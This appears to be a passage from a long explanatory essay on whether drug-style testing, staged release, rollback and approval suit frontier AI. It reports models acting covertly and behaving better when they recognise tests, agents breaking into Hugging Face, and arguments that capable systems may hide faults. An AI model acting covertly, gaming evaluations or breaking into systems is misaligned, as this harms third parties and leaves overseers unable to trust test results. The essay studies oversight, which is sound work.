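In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly, for example by withholding information relevant to their task. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' reasoning to mention a test, and more common when they altered it to leave this out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come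 from the models recognising tests.

A simple formula gives the size of the possible error. Let *s* be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *b* its rate when it does not suspect a test:

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it recognises one. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 5%. If its successor recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1%, although behaviour in real use has not changed. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the share of tests each model recognised, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

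Tests can also overstate the risk, because a model that recognises a simulation may do things that it would avoid where they could hurt someone. AISI noted that this might have affected its results for Astra. The institute still counted the attacks as failures, because the model had broken the rules of the exercise.

Newer models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra lists this evaluation awareness among the limits on what its behaviour tests show, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of it. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most of those tests, which the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes to mean that the developers are losing ground. This is plausible but hard to establish, because harder tests or better training could offset the effect of test recognition by an amount nobody has measured.

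### Scores at the ceiling

Some tests are now too easy to measure the abilities that worry developers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Some of those flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. A perfect score shows only a model's minimum ability, just as passing a proof test shows only a boiler's minimum strength. That is reassuring for a boiler, but it leaves developers without an upper limit on a dangerous ability.

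METR has the same difficulty with its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long, so estimates for very capable models depend on extrapolation.

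Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 8 hours, and the odds of success are inversely proportional to a task's length. A model that completes 8 out of 10 of these tasks has odds of 4 to 1, so its estimated time horizon is 4 × 8 = 32 hours, four times the length of the longest tasks tested.

| Eight-hour tasks completed | Odds of success | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 19 hours |
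| 8 of 10 | 4 to 1 | 32 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 9 to 1 | 72 hours |

One task more or less changes the estimate by a factor of about two. Early predictions of flutter speed were similarly sensitive to small errors, but pilots could get better data by flying faster. To get better data, METR would have to write much longer tasks and pay skilled people to attempt them, which could take months, while a new model can come out within weeks.

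Tests of bad behaviour can instead reach a floor of zero. Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's test, which is a good result, but by the rule of three, zero attempts in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. At that rate, agents that carry out millions of tasks could misbehave tens of thousands of times.

### What a developer can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in about a day because ChatGPT is hosted on computers the company controls. A rollback therefore reaches every user, unlike Takata's recall, which depended on millions of car owners answering a letter. A rollback also needs a good earlier version to return to, which OpenAI still had.

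Rolling back a model does not undo the harm it has already caused. A user who left a job or stopped a treatment on a flattering model's advice still faces the consequences, and will not learn from the rollback alone that the advice was bad. After the July break-in, OpenAI could restrict access to the prototype, but Hugging Face still had to repair its own systems.

Users may also object to losing a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and some protested again.

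Patients had also asked for natalizumab back, and the FDA could weigh the relapses it prevented against a known risk of infection. Nobody had comparable figures on GPT-4o's benefits and harms. Users who wanted it back may have valued a warmth that did them good, or the same eagerness to please that had led to the rollback in April, and it is impossible to tell which from their protests. A developer that expects such protests also has a reason to delay the next withdrawal.

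Developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. Anyone can then copy the file, run the model on their own computers, and train it further so that it stops refusing requests. The developer can stop distributing the file but cannot delete the copies or monitor what people do with them. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so developers that keep their weights private must also keep them secure. OpenAI, for example, encrypts the saved copies of Astra.

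Publishing weights has benefits too, since outside researchers can study the model directly and users do not depend on one company's decisions. People who admired GPT-4o could have kept using it if its weights had been public. But OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities behind the July break-in. If someone finds a dangerous ability in a released model with public weights, the developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

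## The dispute over whether these safeguards suit AI

AI developers test their models, release them in stages, monitor them and withdraw them, much as drug companies do with medicines. People disagree about whether that is enough. Some think careful testing can make up for not understanding how a model works. Others think AI differs from drugs and aircraft in ways that make the testing ineffective, or that new models arrive too fast for anyone to learn from the old ones.

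### Black boxes in medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known defence of unexplained AI, writing about programs that diagnose illness or predict its course. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still cannot say why lithium steadies mood. He added that medical theories are often less reliable than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concluded that a hospital may harm patients if it picks a less accurate program just because doctors can follow its reasoning. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of such programs, and treats London's argument as the best objection to its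 view.

Others doubt that drugs are a good comparison. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, notes that a drug's mechanism stays the same, whereas a program that keeps learning can change after its approval. This objection is weaker for a program whose maker has frozen it, though Stier adds that even a frozen program may encounter new kinds of data. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a related argument that doctors often assume the results of a drug trial hold outside the trial, but a program's accuracy can drop in another hospital in the same city. The varying accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model fits this argument. Drugs such as phenytoin also act differently in different patients, but a doctor can measure the drug's level in the blood and correct the dose.

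*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the comparison misguided because hospitals already demand more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, for instance, because hospitals want to control the ways it can fail. The same objection applies to citing anaesthetics as a precedent for unexplained AI. Patients accept drugs that nobody fully understands partly because an anaesthetist stays in the room and can take over their breathing.

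London attached conditions to his argument that people who repeat it often leave out. He would limit each program to the tasks on which researchers have shown it to be accurate, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. A mammogram reader that has been through a trial like MASAI comes close to meeting these conditions. A frontier model cannot meet them for most of its uses, because nobody has listed those uses, so London's argument gives it much less support.

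### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for the gap between knowing that something works and knowing why. He accepts taking an unexplained drug that saves lives, but worries about a society that relies on many unexplained systems at once, because testing each one separately does not reveal how they interact. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. Drug regulators have the same problem and mostly discover interactions after the drugs go on sale.

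Zittrain's example is a used book about the genetics of flies, which two sellers were offering on Amazon in 2011 for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller always set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other always set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round of repricing multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. A price that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

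Both sellers' rules were easy to understand, however, so the example shows that systems can interact badly even when people understand each part. *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (Scherer, 2017) makes a similar observation about the trading programs that many people blame for the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Understanding single systems would therefore not remove the whole debt. The sellers' example and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are still problems for anyone who relies on testing products one at a time.

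Unexplained systems can also fail in ways that nobody thinks to test. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed the pixels of a cat photo so slightly that it looked the same to people, but Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole. Such an input would almost never arise by accident, but an attacker can search for one. Drug trials offer little guidance here, because nobody searches for the one patient in a million whom a drug will kill in order to give it to that patient.

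The best answer to Zittrain is that people can watch for interactions while systems are in use. Doctors learned how strongly modafinil affected a transplant patient's cyclosporine level by testing her blood. Monitoring works if someone measures the right thing and notices the harm while it is still small. Zittrain proposes recording where organisations rely on unexplained systems and keeping copies of important data and algorithms for researchers to study. Such a record would serve roughly the same purpose for AI as the hip registries did for implants.

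### Approval before release

Scherer thought drug testing was a good model for AI testing but doubted that an agency like the FDA would be practical for such complex technology. Others have since proposed such an agency. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends that regulators approve foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other products on, before they go on the market. Developers would have to show that a model is safe, and outside auditors would check their evidence. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and judged that these models are at least as complex as the riskiest class of medical device.

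In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that officials were studying an order under which developers would release models once they had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the order that President Trump signed in June explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) explains. It sets up a voluntary review before release, limited to 30 days instead of the 90 in an earlier draft.

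The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed FDA-style approval for AI in October, Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. By November he was calling for an international authority modelled on drug control, according to Libnanews' *AI*. Before selling a model, companies would have to give the authority evidence of its benefits and possible harms. The European Union already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but these rules are not an international approval system.

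*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the drug approval system would work for frontier models. It defines approval regulation as mandatory testing and a regulator's power to veto the next step. The two reinforce each other, since companies test carefully when a veto depends on the results. But the system relies on several facts about drugs that may not hold for AI.

- A drug is a particular molecule, so a regulator knows what it has approved. A customer can train an AI model further, or connect it to new tools, and change what it can do.
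- Regulators know where to look for most of a drug's harms, such as damage to the liver, and can estimate how often they occur. With frontier models, people may not have imagined the worst harm, let alone estimated its probability.
- A failed drug usually sits on a shelf and hurts nobody. A thief can copy an unreleased model and use it, so the danger starts during development.
- A company can hardly hide a drug trial, which involves hospitals and funding bodies. A regulator may not see every model or every test.

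The break-in at Hugging Face has since strongly supported the point about development, because a regulator that examined only finished products would have had no reason to examine the prototype responsible.

Supporters of approval have partial answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute would make companies notify regulators before large training runs and document the changes they expect to make to a model. The FDA's plans for approving medical software updates in advance work similarly. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that large training runs need so much computing power that data centre owners could detect them. *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports approval, recommends that governments take several preparatory steps before applying approval to frontier models.

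A Just Security article suggests starting with hacking, because whether a model breaks into a target is fairly objective. Hacking tests have become too easy for the newest models, but a regulator needs to know only whether a model has crossed a threshold, not by how much. The article's author works for one of the people who proposed mandatory review, but the strength of the argument depends on the quality of the tests. The argument would be hard to extend to harms such as encouraging self-harm, because people disagree about how to measure them.

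Money and staff would be another difficulty. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Even drug companies do not always finish the work regulators ask of them. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

Other critics object to the power that approval would give officials. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, expects an AI agency to punish companies that politicians dislike. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech would look like unconstitutional censorship. This objection would probably be weaker against a regulator that reviewed only a model's hacking ability than against one that judged its opinions. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the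 FDA model for AI regulation* concludes that FDA-style review suits particular uses of AI better than the underlying models. That would resemble approving a medical device, but it would not cover dangers a model posed before anyone had chosen a use for it.

The technology writer Alan al-Qareh proposes compulsory insurance instead, in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*. Insurers would assess a model's safety, and developers would pay for the harm it caused. The Hartford company's boiler insurance showed that insurers have good reason to inspect carefully. But Hartford could count 170 explosions in a single year, and AI insurers have no comparable record for pricing a disaster that has never happened.

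Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. When American drug law began in 1906, regulators had no power to block a new drug, and the law took decades to reach its present form. AI regulators could also learn gradually. Carpenter and Ezell's main reservation is that the worst harm from AI might come early and be hard to recover from. Lawmakers could learn from the sulphanilamide and thalidomide disasters because those disasters, though terrible, came to an end.

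### The first critical try

There is a similar dispute over releasing models in small steps. In March 2025 OpenAI published its approach to safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most work as well as people, to arrive in a single leap. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. It wrote that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

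Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that these safeguards do not suit it. Engineers learn from failures because they survive them, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's view, AI developers will learn only from systems too weak to overpower humanity, and those lessons must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often cannot repair after launch.

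Trial and error works badly when a failure is final. Suppose a developer releases 37 models over five years and each independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99³⁷, or 31%. One failure might be worth what the developer learns if it can repair the damage, but if nobody can, there is no later model to benefit from the lesson. The 1% is invented, and people who disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares would mostly dispute the probability of such a failure, not the arithmetic.

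In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky gave a more specific reason for doubting tests on weaker systems. One problem he expects in very capable systems is that they will deliberately look better behaved than they are. If this problem emerges after about half of the others as systems improve, the rest will first appear in systems that can already hide them.

Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to that essay soon afterwards. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn useful things before then. Researchers can build weaker systems that fail in similar ways, study the failures and find out which remedies work, as in other kinds of research. He also conceded to Yudkowsky that nothing forces a company to solve the problem before building a more powerful system, and thought this made the institutional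 task much harder than usual.

They disagree about whether weak systems show a milder form of the failure that strong ones would have. Small masonry arches do, because they have the same line of thrust as large ones. But the damping of Lind's wing gave no useful sign of flutter until the wing reached about three-quarters of its flutter speed. There is evidence for both sides in AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face revealed a dangerous tendency while people could still contain it, and OpenAI then trained its next model against it, which is the kind of learning Christiano describes. But OpenAI had missed earlier signs, and the new model did worse than its predecessor on the British government's test of a different kind of attack.

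### Looking inside the models

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers should not have to rely on a model's behaviour alone. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it works out an answer. Amodei wanted researchers to be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027 with something like a brain scan, and he feared that very powerful models might arrive before that was possible. If the scan worked, a model could not pass just by behaving well when it recognised a test.

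Doubts about explanations began in medicine, where many programs come with a second, simpler program that explains the first one's answers. HealthExec summarises a critique by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and their colleagues, who point out that the simple program only approximates the complicated one, which still makes the decisions. If the two agree on 95% of 10,000 patients, doctors will have misleading explanations for the other 500. Those may well be the unusual cases, for which doctors most need an explanation.

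London thinks that explanations can also lead people to misuse a program. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was right for patients who received that care, but a doctor who concluded from this pattern that asthma protects people might send such patients home.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts that these explanations are partial but holds that they can help doctors use a program well and justify their decisions. Doctors may also ignore a program they don't understand, so they could do better with a less accurate program that they follow more often. In a hypothetical example, doctors alone are right 75% of the time, an opaque program 90% and an explainable one 85%. If doctors follow the opaque program in 40% of cases and the explainable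 one in 80%, they will be right 81% of the time with the first and 83% with the second.

Not all of these objections apply to Amodei, because he is not proposing a simplified account for users. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised one that does apply when he argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably detect a deceptive model. The methods make errors, and failing to find a dangerous pattern does not prove that the model has none. He still thought the methods were worth using alongside other checks.

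Boiler inspectors had the same trouble with the cracked drum at Cockenzie, but engineers kept using magnetic particles and similar methods because these catch many defects that a pressure test misses. Flight testing also supports Nanda's position. An imperfect model of Lind's wing, combined with measurements, gave a safe prediction of flutter long before the measurements alone did.

### Seven weeks at the front

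All the older safeguards took time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from early 2024 to mid-2026 a top model's median lead over its rivals was about seven weeks. The table compares that lead with how long some of the older safeguards took.

| What people had to wait for | Time | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline for a control chart, at one sample per working day | 5 weeks | 0.7 |
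| The first liver failure in the long fialuridine trial | 13 weeks | 1.9 |
| A CUSUM chart to show that a sepsis model had become less accurate | 6 months | 3.7 |
| The main result of MASAI, after the last woman enrolled | 3 years | 22 |
| The first report of harm from a drug that was later withdrawn (median, launched after 1960) | 4 years | 30 |
| The withdrawal of such a drug, counted from its launch | 10 years | 75 |

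The comparison somewhat overstates how fast AI changes. Seven weeks is the time before any rival takes the lead, and a single company may release major models less often. Hospitals and businesses also keep using older models, so evidence about them remains useful. Successive models from one company often share much of their training, so a fault in one is a reason to look for it in the next.

AI developers can also gather some evidence much faster than drug companies. A drug trial takes years partly because patients join slowly, whereas hundreds of millions of people may use a new model in its first week. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within three days. Having many users helps developers detect rare harms that appear quickly, but it doesn't speed up the detection of harms that develop slowly in each person, such as loss of skill or dependence on a chatbot.

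Al-Qareh argues against approval because AI models develop faster than drugs. By his figures, a drug takes ten years to reach patients and an AI model is out of date in six months, so a model that waited years for a licence would be obsolete by the time it was released. People who worry about the safeguards conclude from the same figures that developers should release models more slowly.

### Proposals to slow down

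In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Neither commitment limited how fast the companies could develop AI.

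Others saw no need for a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied this a few days later, according to the Indian news service ETV Bharat, and mentioned that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety. His example supports leaving the decision to each developer, but it is weaker evidence about developers who would rather not delay. A short lead over rivals gives every developer a reason not to delay. If the lead lasts seven weeks, a company that waits 13 weeks for a slow harm to appear can expect rivals to pass it. OpenAI complained of losing ground this way after its pauses that summer.

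Coordination would spread the burden, but only among those who take part. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. In May he had pulled a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security. Carpenter and Ezell think differences between countries matter more for AI than for drugs, because the harm can cross borders and developers can move where the rules are weakest. They also point out that European drug regulation became stricter over time to match America's, though many people would have expected America's to loosen instead.

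On 29 September, six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Just Security had objected in June that voluntary arrangements reach only developers who are already willing to cooperate, and only for as long as they remain willing.
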